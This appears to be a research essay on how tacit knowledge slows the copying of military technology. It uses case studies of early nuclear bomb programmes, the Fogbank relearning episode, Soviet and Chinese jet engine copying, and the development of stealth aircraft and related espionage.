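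The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended this cooperation. The scientists had agreed to leave their written records in America, so they had to rely mainly on memory when Britain began its own project. MacKenzie and Spinardi date the start to 1947, a year later than Hymans does. Britain planned to copy the Nagasaki bomb, and former members of the mission helped write a working manual, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially useful. He remembered a great deal because he had been gathering information for the Soviets, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers with him.

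The team could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked. But two dozen people could not have taken part in all the work of a laboratory of 3,000, and they often knew what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. Their knowledge of plutonium metal was sketchy, and none of them knew how to make containers that molten plutonium would not attack. They also had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were still at Los Alamos. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to handle both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

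The British bomb also stopped being a copy of the American one. The British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon, so they planned to finish assembling it in flight, but then they worried about an accident during that step. In September 1950 William Penney, who led the project, decided to change the central part of the design, and the team changed it again in 1951. Each change made the American success weaker evidence that the British bomb would work. The team solved some of the remaining problems only just before the test in October 1952.

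Britain took five years to build an atomic bomb, compared with three for the United States, and missing skills were only one reason. Other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on making fissile material. Britain also had to repeat experiments because American secrecy denied it the results, which were explicit knowledge. It changed the design because of its own views on safety.

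Some of Britain's delay probably came from a lack of skill. In the last year the British team was still struggling with both the design and the supply of plutonium, so the design work must have been holding up the bomb, or very nearly so. The Soviet designers had years to prepare while they waited for plutonium. Britain's experience is therefore better evidence than the Soviet Union's that a lack of skill can delay a bomb, though it does not show by how many months.

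The table compares the first five programmes, using MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates.

| Country | Had people who had worked with an earlier successful team | Began by copying an earlier bomb | Years from start to first test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No | No | 3 |
| Soviet Union | No | Yes | 4 |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| France | No | No | 5 |
| China | No | No | About 9 |

Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took a year longer to build a bomb than the Soviet Union, which had stolen documents but nobody from Los Alamos. If experienced people mattered more than anything else, Britain should have been the fastest of the four countries that followed the United States. The Soviet project had Stalin's full support, while the British one had to compete for staff and money. This difference in resources seems to have outweighed whatever the British gained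 from their wartime experience.

China had some foreign help with reactors and uranium plants, but very little with the weapon. The experts sent by the Soviet Union included two weapon designers, whom their Chinese colleagues remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, the two men left behind shredded papers on implosion, which the Chinese managed to read.

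### Copying when material was not the obstacle

Each country in these cases had to produce fissile material as well as design a bomb, so it is hard to tell how long the design would have taken if the material had been ready. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised this problem, and pointed out that Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, was an exception because it could use the national stock of fissile material.

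Livermore opened in September 1952. Staff with the right clearance could read what Los Alamos had written, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb, tested in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first successful test in March 1955, 30 months after it opened. Los Alamos had taken 27 months to get from Serber's first lectures to the test in New Mexico.

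Livermore's early failures are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they appear, because the laboratory was deliberately trying something new. It had the documents, the material and the money, but it hoped to make smaller weapons, so its first two bombs used an unusual form of uranium that Los Alamos had not chosen. A team that copied an existing design might have succeeded at once. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in 1995, every other country's first test seemed to have worked, which is surprising if success depends on skills that only an experienced team has. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was a later exception, producing an explosion of less than a kiloton.

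Pakistan may be a clearer example. American officials said that China gave it a detailed, tested bomb design. Dennis, citing news reports, says that China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If both reports are true, Pakistan had a design and material, and mainly lacked skill and equipment. It still took several years to learn how to make an implosion bomb work. One American official said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". The details are uncertain because Pakistan kept its programme secret.

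Iraq had money and bought much of its equipment from Western companies, including machines that earlier programmes had to build themselves. It was still short of skilled people, and by 1991 it had produced at least five bomb designs without settling on one. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this as a sign that buying equipment does not remove the need for tacit knowledge. But Iraq did not have enough fissile material for even one bomb, so the skills to design a weapon would not have given it one by 1991. Hymans blames the programme's slow progress on bad management.

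Dennis's clearest example is the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles to break up atoms. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley published many papers on it, but physicists who read them often failed to build one without help from someone from Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his would work. Lawrence was not hiding anything, and a cyclotron did not require a scarce material like plutonium, so the failures were most likely due to a lack of practical experience.

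Tacit knowledge can become less important over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Later, manufacturers built the skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. Companies now sell particle accelerators as well. The gas centrifuge also came to require less tacit knowledge as ordinary machine tools became good enough to make the parts.

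On this evidence, a lack of tacit knowledge slows copying, but nobody has shown that it determines how long a bomb programme takes. It probably delayed Britain and Pakistan. In the Soviet Union the supply of material mattered more, and elsewhere management or political choice did. Dennis calls it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He expects a country without tacit knowledge to fail more often at the start, spend more and take longer.

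### Fogbank

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that countries might lose their nuclear weapons skills by accident, without disarming. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff to discuss the laboratory's future. The group worried that designers would lose their judgement if they could no longer carry out nuclear tests. Another senior figure at the laboratory asked people to imagine a team, twenty years later, finding that a stored weapon had changed in appearance. The team would call the laboratory to ask whether the weapon was still safe and would still work, and the question was whether anyone could rely on the answer.

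About fifteen years later, the United States found that it had forgotten how to make a material used in one of its own warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of American warheads, wanted to refurbish the W76, the warhead on many of the Trident missiles that American submarines carry. For this it needed the material, which is classified and has the code name Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks government programmes for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the NNSA had produced the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year later than planned, after spending $69 million on problems with Fogbank.

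Fox News, in *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*, quoted the GAO's explanation that the agency that last made Fogbank, in the 1980s, "had kept few records of the process". Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had since retired or left. Experts had to search old records and work out the process again. In May 2009 the Los Angeles Times reported, in *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, that a government spokesman said all the problems with Fogbank had been solved.

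Some people saw the delay as proof that the United States was losing its expertise in nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and campaign group, disagreed and said that the GAO had found bad management. The GAO did criticise the NNSA for not properly carrying out its plan to avoid delays, even though the agency had identified Fogbank as a high risk. The two explanations are compatible, since the knowledge was gone but the agency might have recovered it in time with better management.

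The Fogbank case shows that a country can lose the ability to make part of a nuclear weapon within about twenty years, even while it keeps thousands of the weapons, and that it can regain that ability. The NNSA had lost most of the documents as well as the people, a worse position than the one MacKenzie and Spinardi described, yet it finished only a year late. The work began before the deadline, so the relearning took more than a year. But Fogbank was one material, and the United States still had the rest of its weapons industry, plenty of money and old warheads to examine. A country that had lost everything at once would have far more to relearn.

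### Simulation in place of tests

A country that gives up nuclear tests can still train designers on computer simulations, but it is difficult to find out whether this would preserve their judgement, because a test is the best way to show that the judgement is right. As in the comparison with flint tools, a new generation might become skilled but be unable to tell whether it had the same skill as the earlier one.

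The United States had some experience of this when it stopped testing for about three years from 1958 under a voluntary moratorium. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust the computer programs more during that time, especially as some senior staff left. When testing resumed, a test of the effects of aging on weapons showed that the programs had badly underestimated them, and confidence in many American weapons fell at once.

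Later programs and computers were much better, and designers said they now understood the effects that had caused the trouble. They also said that the weapons of 1958 had been more forgiving than later ones. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who had studied the Livermore laboratory, described how the remaining designers were trying to train successors through simulated testing. Trainees had to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been lying in filing cabinets. Even a change of glue in an old weapon could worry a design team.

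Simulation keeps a community of weapons designers working and practising, which should slow the loss of skill. It cannot fully replace testing for checking new designs. But a country that only wants to maintain weapons it has already tested needs much less judgement than one that wants to invent new ones, and a country that wants a basic bomb may need even less.

### Could a country rebuild the weapon?

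MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to exaggerate the effect of losing these skills. People would still know a bomb was possible, so they would not give up after early failures. Engineers could learn some of the same skills by working on nuclear power or conventional explosives. And a country might make a crude weapon without repeating the large programmes of the past. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from August 1995, they said nothing in their research ruled out someone making a crude device fairly quickly. They thought South Africa had taken such short cuts to some extent.

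In the Nth Country Experiment, two or three physicists designed a bomb from published sources, which also suggests that a country could recover the design within a few years. The experiment is weaker evidence about the rest of the work, because nobody tried to build the bomb.

These qualifications weaken the claim that the technology would be lost. There are practical reasons to expect relearning to be easier than the original discovery, although MacKenzie and Spinardi said there was no reason in principle to expect this. A country starting again would know which methods had worked, and it would have better tools. It would also have its own records, whereas the British had to reconstruct theirs from memory. If it also had to make new fissile material, it might take about five years, as Britain did, though a poor or badly run state could take much longer. A country that still had plutonium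 would probably need less time.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that a disarmed state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. He therefore treats disarmament as a scale, from a state that takes its bombs apart but keeps the components and factories to one that gives up all the means of making bombs. A state's skills would fade as it moved along the scale, but skills are only one part of a larger system that also includes institutions, materials and political support. States with nuclear power stations or nuclear submarines would find it easier to rebuild their weapons.

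Relearning how to build nuclear weapons could be slow enough to matter even if it were certain to succeed. Some people who favour disarmament hope that countries without weapons could still deter one another by being ready to build them again. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes the arms control specialist Christopher Ford, who doubts that they could rely on this because weapon design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". MacKenzie and Spinardi saw an advantage in the same difficulty, because inspectors and intelligence agencies might discover the work while a country was still making new fissile material and relearning the skills.

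## Copying jet engines

Jet engines show more clearly than atomic bombs how much a lack of skill slows copying, because building them doesn't require fissile material. The idea has been public since the early 1930s, the metals can be bought, and governments have sold working engines to their rivals. Even so, some rivals needed decades to build equally good engines.

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and forces the hot gas out the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. On its way out, the gas turns a turbine, a wheel with metal blades around its rim, and the turbine powers the compressor.

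### Whittle, von Ohain and the American copy

Frank Whittle, a 22-year-old British air force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry saw no reason to keep it secret, so anyone could read it once it was published. The German physicist Hans von Ohain began work on his own engine a few years later, and historians disagree about whether he knew of the patent. Both men ran their first engines in 1937. The aircraft manufacturer Heinkel backed von Ohain, while Whittle's small company was short of money. Germany flew the first jet aircraft in August 1939, and Britain flew its first in May 1941.

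In 1941 Britain gave Whittle's engine to the United States. One engine, drawings of a newer version and a few people from Whittle's company reached Boston on 1 October. General Electric set out to copy it. It already made turbochargers, in which hot engine exhaust spins a small turbine, so it knew something about metals for hot blades. It ran its first copy in April 1942, and the Bell XP-59A flew with two of the copies on 2 October.

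The Americans therefore flew copies of the engine a year after receiving it. They had a working example, the drawings, people who had built the original and a manufacturer with related experience. The engine worked, but the aircraft was slower than the best propeller fighters.

### The Nene sale

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union copied captured German jet engines. They wore out quickly because Germany had been short of the rare metals that good turbine blades need. The best engine of the day was the Rolls-Royce Nene. *Rolls-Royce Engines*, from Grace's Guide, says the company designed and built it in five months and first ran it in October 1944.

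According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow ordered 20 Nenes and Derwents, a smaller Rolls-Royce engine, in the spring of 1946 without inquiring first. The British government needed money and Soviet timber. The Air Ministry was not worried, because Rolls-Royce was confident of staying well ahead of any customer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be making copies in three to five years, but the prime minister, Clement Attlee, approved the sale. Hansard (1951) records a minister telling Parliament that Britain had sold the Soviet Union 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents in 1947, and that neither engine was still on the secret list at the time.

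The Soviets put the Nene into a new fighter, the MiG-15, which first flew on 30 December 1947. Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet That Shocked the West* says the prototypes used British engines, so that flight is not evidence of copying. The copy, the RD-45, was ready by the time the fighter went into mass production. *The Comet Affair* says the first copies were in MiG-15s 18 months after the first shipment, half as long as Bevin's most pessimistic guess. The copies came about four years after the Nene's first run in 1944.

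The copy of the Derwent shows most clearly that the slow steps were replacing an alloy and fixing faults found in testing. Soviet engineers redrew the parts in metric units and analysed the metals fairly quickly. Then they had to find a substitute for Nimonic 80, the nickel-chromium alloy in the turbine blades. Nimonic 80 resists creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. They found an alloy that withstood heat as well as Nimonic 80, but it crept. They had a copy on the test stand by the end of 1947, but its fuel burned unevenly and cracked the combustion chambers. The engine passed a 100-hour test in September 1948.

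The Soviets may have received technical documentation as well as the engines, according to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500*. Even so, they did well compared with Pratt & Whitney, an American manufacturer that built the Nene under licence. The first American fighter to use a Nene, the Grumman Panther, also first flew on a British-built engine, only about a month before the MiG-15.

Several popular stories about the sale are doubtful. Daily Kos' *Icons of Aviation History The MiG 15* says Soviet visitors wore soft-soled shoes at the Rolls-Royce factory to pick up metal shavings. They would have learned little from the shavings, because they soon had 55 whole engines to analyse, and the composition of the metal was not the hard part. We Are The Mighty repeats a story that the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan won the engines in a bet, but Moscow had placed an ordinary order for them.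 Stalin supposedly asked who in their right mind would sell such a thing, but the remark circulates in more than one wording.

### The copied bomber

The Soviet Union was already working on a much larger copy. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in Siberia, and the Soviet government kept them. Engineers under the designer Andrei Tupolev took one apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, almost three years after the first B-29 landed and a little under two years after Stalin ordered the copy. The air force received it in 1949.

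Differences in units of measurement created a surprising amount of work for the Soviet engineers copying the B-29. American mills rolled aluminium sheet to fractions of an inch and Soviet mills to millimetres. Thicker sheet made the bomber heavier and thinner sheet made it weaker, so the engineers had to choose a thickness for each part and check its strength again. The B-29 also contained instruments, radios and electric motors that Soviet industry did not make, so hundreds of factories and research institutes had to learn to produce them or find substitutes.

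Tupolev did not have to copy the engines, because the Tu-4 used a Soviet piston engine descended from the American Wright R-1820, which Soviet factories had built under licence in the 1930s. They assembled the first ones from imported American kits and went on to make nearly 14,000. By 1947, the engine makers had more than a decade of practice with this family of engines. Smithsonian magazine repeats the story that the copies even had the ashtrays and chewing-gum containers that American crews had rigged up. That is hard to verify, and the Tu-4 was not an exact copy in any case, since its guns were Soviet too.

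### The dispute over the Avon

After the Nene sale, the American government tried to stop Britain from exporting its next important engine, the Rolls-Royce Avon. The Avon had an axial-flow compressor, which drives air straight through the engine and is more efficient than the Nene's compressor, which flung the air outwards. Britain wanted to sell the Avon abroad in the Comet, the first jet airliner. American officials feared that the Soviets would get hold of an Avon and copy it for bombers able to reach the United States and return.

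As safeguards, Britain offered to have its technicians do all scheduled maintenance on British territory for an engine's first 18 months, and to carry spare engines abroad only on British ships. Officials also considered chaining the spares to the floor and giving the embassy the key, but decided this was excessive.

Events in 1954 made the argument moot. Britain grounded the Comet after several of the airliners had broken up in flight. On May Day, large new Soviet bombers flew over Moscow with axial-flow engines that seemed more powerful than the Comet's. The Soviets had built these engines without an Avon to copy, so a ban on exporting it would have delayed them little, if at all.

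Refusing to sell the Nene in 1946 would probably have gained more. The Soviets then had only German engines and some early designs of their own, and Smithsonian magazine argues that without the British engine the MiG-15 could not have competed for control of the air over Korea in 1950. By 1954 they had spent years building and improving the Nene. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that their version was "superior to any jet engine we have today". The Nene gave the Soviets a good engine several years early and gave their engineers practice.

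### Argentina and Egypt

Other countries had the same engine and got much less from it. Sirrs's *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* describes how Britain delivered Nenes and Derwents to Argentina as part payment of its war debt. Argentina hired the German designer Kurt Tank, who brought some 60 other German experts. In June 1950 it flew a swept-wing fighter with a Nene. It wanted to make as many parts as possible at home, except the engine. Shoddy parts, inexperienced technicians and a shortage of money held up the project. In 1956, after a coup, the air force chose an American fighter instead.

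Egypt tried to make jet engines and had a plant for reverse engineering French ones. In the early 1960s it hired Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian who had developed engines for both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Brandner recruited about 250 German and Austrian specialists. They ran a new engine in June 1963 but never got it to work well enough, and Egypt ended its fighter project in 1969.

Brandner's team had plenty of tacit knowledge but no industry to support it. According to Sirrs, Egypt was short of experts, tools, materials and wind tunnels, and it had trouble paying salaries on time. The Soviet Union was poor in 1947, but it already made aircraft engines by the thousand, so it could mass-produce copies of an imported one.

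### Why turbine blades are hard to make

Jet engines have become much harder to copy since the Nene, largely because of their turbine blades. The gas that hits the first row of blades in a modern engine is roughly 1,500 to 1,700°C, while the nickel alloys in the blades melt at about 1,300 to 1,400°C. The blades also spin so fast that each one pulls outwards with a force greater than the weight of a car.

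A jet engine's turbine blades are hollow so that air can cool them and keep them from melting. The air comes from the compressor and is hot, but much cooler than the burning gas. It flows through narrow channels inside each blade, leaves through tiny holes, and spreads over the surface in a thin protective film. A ceramic coating keeps out more of the heat.

Workers make the channels by placing a brittle ceramic core of the same shape inside a wax model of the blade. They build a ceramic mould around the wax, melt the wax out, pour in the metal and dissolve the core with chemicals. If the core cracks or shifts by a fraction of a millimetre, one wall of the blade comes out too thin.

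How the metal solidifies also matters, because molten metal normally freezes into many small crystals, and hot blades tend to crack along the boundaries between them. Aakash explains in *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* how manufacturers avoid this by casting each blade as a single crystal, a method that came into use in the 1980s. They cool the mould gradually from one end, so the metal freezes in one direction. The growing crystals have to pass through a narrow spiral passage before they reach the blade, and only one gets through.

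A small disturbance or a trace of dissolved gas can start a second crystal and ruin the blade. Aakash says established manufacturers get usable blades from only 50 to 70 per cent of their castings, and a newcomer would get a far smaller share for years. These figures are rough, because he is a commentator and manufacturers guard their yields, but they show how much practice matters. If an engine needs 60 blades, a manufacturer with a yield of 60 per cent has to cast 100, and one with a yield of 15 per cent has to cast 400.

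### What a rival can learn from a finished blade

A rival that buys an engine can cut open a blade, measure its channels and holes, analyse the alloy and use X-rays to find the crystal's orientation. It then knows in great detail what it has to make.

A copier who has the blade still does not know how to make it. The copier cannot tell from the blade how fast the mould cooled, what the core consisted of or how long each heat treatment lasted. Nor can the copier tell how many castings the manufacturer threw away, or what the workers changed when too many were failing. An appendix to a report by the National Academies, which advise the American government, records a similar view, that the critical technology of jet engines lies in design, materials and manufacturing processes, not in the end products.

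Aakash thinks that part of the secret is in the trace elements that manufacturers add to prevent particular failures. A good laboratory could detect many of these elements, though not tell which ones mattered or why, so they are probably easier to copy than the process.

The rival can find out by trial and error, but each trial is slow. Aakash says that it can take months to learn whether a single change to the process has helped. A modern blade should last for about 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of continuous running. By comparison, the Soviet copy of the Derwent had to pass a 100-hour test, which takes just over four days.

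### China's engines

Even with the manufacturer's help, a country can take decades to learn to make a jet engine. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and the machinery to make the Spey, a military engine. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues report in *Powering Proliferation* that production of the Chinese version, the WS-9, should have taken about ten years to start. The production line did not turn out domestically made engines until 2013, 37 years after the sale.

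Western countries stopped most arms sales to China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and China turned to Russia. Under a 1992 agreement, Russia provided Su-27 fighters, a licence to build the airframe, assembly lines and advisers who worked in Chinese factories. China kept buying the fighter's engine, the AL-31F. Holderness and colleagues count four engines bought in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011.

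Meanwhile, China was developing the WS-10, an engine of the same class. Holderness and colleagues say Chinese engineers reverse-engineered it from the Su-27's technology, while other accounts trace it to the CFM56, a French-American airliner engine. It first ran in the 1990s, and Chinese media reported that factories made 266 between 2010 and 2012. Mass production came almost two decades after the Russian agreement, and China kept importing Russian engines. According to UA.News' *China reportedly begins equipping carrier-based fighters with domestic engines*, newer versions of China's main fighters had all switched to Chinese engines by 2026, except the J-15T, which flies from aircraft carriers. State television showed a new J-15T with Russian engines as late as 2025, but photographs taken just before the 2026 Zhuhai air show showed one with WS-10s.

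China began developing the WS-15, a more powerful engine for the J-20 stealth fighter, in the late 1990s. According to Trud's *Китай направи пробив*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on the magazine Military Watch, a J-20 tested a single WS-15 in January 2022 and flew with two in June 2023, and the first J-20 to leave the production line with two flew on 27 December 2025. The last big obstacle, according to the same report, was mass-producing single-crystal blades and turbine discs of good enough quality. J-20s with WS-15s appeared regularly at the factory in Chengdu during 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ*.

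These reports rely mostly on photographs and video, which are good evidence that the aircraft exist but show little about how well the engines work. VietNamNet puts the WS-15's thrust at about 19 tonnes, more than the F119, which powers the American F-22. Nobody outside China knows how long the engine lasts. A few years earlier, Holderness and colleagues had written that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon expected China to make gradual progress on engines, according to FlightGlobal.

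The F-22 entered service in 2005, 20 years before the first production J-20 flew with the WS-15, so the lag is at least 20 years if the WS-15 is as good as the F119. China is further behind in airliner engines, which have to run much longer between overhauls. It started work on one, the CJ-1000A, in 2009 and planned to produce it by 2015. Aakash does not expect it to power a Chinese airliner before 2030.

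### Why the Soviet copies took years and the Chinese engines decades

| Copy | When the rival got the original or the licence | Result | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American copy of Whittle's engine | October 1941 | First flight, October 1942 | 1 year |
| Soviet copy of the Nene | 1947 | Copies in MiG-15s | About 18 months |
| Soviet copy of the B-29 | 1944 | First flight, May 1947 | Almost 3 years |
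| Chinese WS-10, if based on the Su-27's engine | 1992 | Mass production, about 2010 | About 18 years |
| Chinese version of the Spey | 1976 | Home-made engines, 2013 | 37 years |

The table exaggerates the contrast a little, because a first flight is an easier goal than mass production. But the Soviets were mass-producing both the Nene and the B-29 within about five years of getting them, so most of the difference is real.

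Some of the difference comes from how badly each country needed its own engine. After 1947 the Soviet Union could not count on buying more engines from the West, and Stalin wanted the fighters at once. China could buy engines from Russia, so it could tolerate delays in developing its own. It put the J-20 fighter into service in 2017 without waiting for the WS-15 engine.

The Soviet Union also started with more experience than China. It had experienced engine factories and had already copied two German jets. Holderness and colleagues conclude that China has had enough money but too little technical knowledge. Its engineers have lacked decades of specialised practice, and its factories still import the most complex machine tools. Spying has not made up for this. An American court convicted the engineer Xiaoqing Zheng over stolen trade secrets about turbine seals, and a Chinese intelligence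 officer, Xu Yanjun, tried to get manufacturing data from experts at Western companies. But Holderness and colleagues found that Chinese firms had been unable to use such information to build better engines. In 2017, Chinese analysts blamed the strategy of imitation itself for replacing efforts to build up knowledge at home.

The engines are probably the most important difference. The Nene had solid blades and did not have to last long, whereas a modern fighter engine needs hollow, single-crystal blades that survive for thousands of hours. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue more generally that modern weapons have become too complex to imitate quickly. Russia's record supports this. It inherited one of the most experienced engine industries in the world, yet Aakash puts it consistently about a decade behind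 the West. Holderness and colleagues put China's lag at roughly 30 years for most of its history. If both figures are about right, an experienced industry would have shortened China's lag by perhaps 20 years, to about ten.

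## Stealth aircraft and the limits of espionage

Besides an engine, a stealth aircraft needs a shape that returns very little radar energy, coatings that absorb some of the rest, and software that keeps the awkward shape in the air. A Soviet physicist openly published the theory behind the shape in 1962, and Chinese hackers later stole files on the finished American aircraft. Even so, China's first stealth fighter entered service 12 years after the American F-22, the aircraft it was meant to match.

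### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar sends out radio waves and detects those that bounce back. Designers of stealth aircraft weaken this echo mainly through the aircraft's shape. They tilt its surfaces and align its edges so that most of the waves bounce away from the radar. They also store the weapons inside, and they curve the air intakes so that the waves cannot reach the front of the engine directly. Coatings absorb some of the waves that would still return.

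Engineers express the strength of the echo as a radar cross section, the area of an ideal reflector that would send back the same amount. The F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, had the cross section of a golf ball, according to The Diplomat, and the F-22 has that of a metal marble. The range at which a radar detects an aircraft depends on the fourth root of the cross section:

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

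Here R is the detection range and σ is the radar cross section. The fourth root makes stealth hard to achieve and easy to spoil, as some invented figures show. Suppose a radar detects an ordinary fighter, with a cross section of 5 square metres, at 200 kilometres. To cut that range to 20 kilometres, designers have to make the cross section 10,000 times smaller, or 0.0005 square metres. Now suppose a badly fitted panel adds 0.0045 square metres. The panel adds less than 50 metres to the ordinary fighter's detection range, but it raises the stealth fighter's from 20 kilometres to about 36.

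Factories therefore have to work with extreme care. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) cites a case in which three loose screws, with heads sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch, compromised a stealth aircraft.

### Ufimtsev's theory

The Soviet physicist was Pyotr Ufimtsev. Other physicists could already calculate how radio waves reflect from a smooth surface, but their method gave poor answers for sharp edges, which scatter waves in many directions. Ufimtsev worked out what the edges contribute, which engineers could add to the reflection from the surfaces. The Soviet authorities let him publish because they saw no military value in the work.

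The US Air Force had Ufimtsev's book translated in 1971. Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at the Skunk Works, Lockheed's division for secret aircraft, found the translation in the mid-1970s while developing a computer program to predict the radar return of a whole aircraft. Ben Rich, who ran the division, later gave Ufimtsev's theory much of the credit, though accounts differ on how far Lockheed depended on it. Lockheed's program could handle only flat panels, so the engineers designed an aircraft made of them.

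The shape was so bad aerodynamically that Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, Lockheed's most famous designer, thought it would never fly. Gilli and Gilli write that without software that adjusted the controls many times a second, the F-117 "could not even taxi straight". That software drew on more than twenty years of work on computer-assisted flight.

The Soviet Union had the theory first but built no stealth aircraft from it. Its officials did not see that the theory could be used to design one, so they never discovered that they would also need good flight-control software. The American engineers had a use for the theory as soon as they read it. Keeping Ufimtsev's book secret might have delayed Lockheed, but it would not have given the Soviet Union a stealth aircraft.

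### How far behind Russia and China were

Lockheed flew the first of two small prototypes, code-named Have Blue, in December 1977. The F-117 entered service in October 1983, and its pilots flew it at night from a remote base in Nevada. The American government did not admit that it existed until November 1988. But in August 1980, before the F-117 had flown, the defence secretary had already told reporters the most important fact, that the United States had found a way to make aircraft very hard to detect.

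In 1991, F-117s bombed Baghdad, one of the most heavily defended cities in the world, without losing an aircraft. A Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117 in March 1999. According to The Diplomat, Russia and China both examined the downed aircraft extensively.

| Aircraft | Country | First flight | Entered service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have Blue | United States | December 1977 | Prototype only |
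| F-117 | United States | June 1981 | October 1983 |
| F-22 | United States | September 1997 | December 2005 |
| F-35 | United States | December 2006 | July 2015 |
| Su-57 | Russia | January 2010 | December 2020 |
| J-20 | China | January 2011 | Autumn 2017 |

These dates give lags of anything from 2 to 37 years.

| Events compared | China's lag (J-20) | Russia's lag (Su-57) |
| --- | --- | --- |
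| First flight, from Have Blue | 33 years | 32 years |
| Entry into service, from the F-117 | 34 years | 37 years |
| First flight, from the F-22 | 13 years | 12 years |
| Entry into service, from the F-22 | 12 years | 15 years |
| First flight, from the F-35 | 4 years | 3 years |
| Entry into service, from the F-35 | 2 years | 5 years |

Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) puts the American lead in introducing a stealth aircraft at more than four decades, which is too long by any of these measures. The lag behind the F-117 is the best measure of how long Russia and China went without any stealth aircraft, but it overstates how long they needed to build one. Neither country made an equivalent of the F-117, a slow bomber that could not defend itself in the air, and both waited and built fighters instead. The comparison with the F-35 understates the American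 lead, because the F-35 was at least the third kind of stealth aircraft the Americans had made.

The F-22 is the closest match for the J-20, and most of the J-20's 12-year lag behind it seems to have come from a late start. By Gilli and Gilli's dates, the F-22 took about twenty years to go from project start to service. China began its project in the late 1990s and also took about twenty years. If the J-20 were as good as the F-22, China would have needed no longer than the United States, despite starting from a much weaker industry.

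*Buy, Build, or Steal*, an American paper from the time of the J-20's first test flights, predicted that difficulties with engines, electronics and integrating the systems would keep China from deploying the aircraft until about 2020. China deployed it three years sooner than predicted, partly by accepting weaker engines.

### What the hackers took

The best-documented case of stealth data theft is that of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors'*, Su admitted in March 2016 that he had conspired with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014 to steal data from American companies, including Boeing.

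Su supplied the technical judgement, telling the hackers which people, companies and technologies to target. One of them would break in and email Su lists of files, and Su would choose which ones to steal. He then translated some of the stolen material into Chinese. The Justice Department's press release on Su's 46-month prison sentence, *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*, identifies the two hackers as Chinese military officers. The three men addressed reports on their work to a department of the Chinese general staff.

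Much of the material concerned the C-17, a non-stealth transport aircraft. One hacker claimed to have stolen 85,000 C-17 files, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Segal's *After Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next for US-China Relationship* gives a total of 630,000 files stolen from Boeing. Prosecutors calculated that just seven of the C-17 manuals would have cost at least $1.5 million to write.

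The record on stealth fighters is thinner. Su admitted exchanging emails that showed documents on the F-22 and F-35 had been stolen. According to Defense One's *US arrests Chinese aerospace exec in hacking conspiracy* (2014), investigators believed that the group had drawings of F-22 parts and a flight-test plan for the F-35. Such documents would be useful to an aircraft manufacturer, but they are far from a complete design.

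Su thought the data was worth more than that. AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016) quotes emails in which he wrote that the F-35 material would let China "catch up rapidly with U.S. levels" and stand easily on the giant's shoulders. He hoped to sell the data, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

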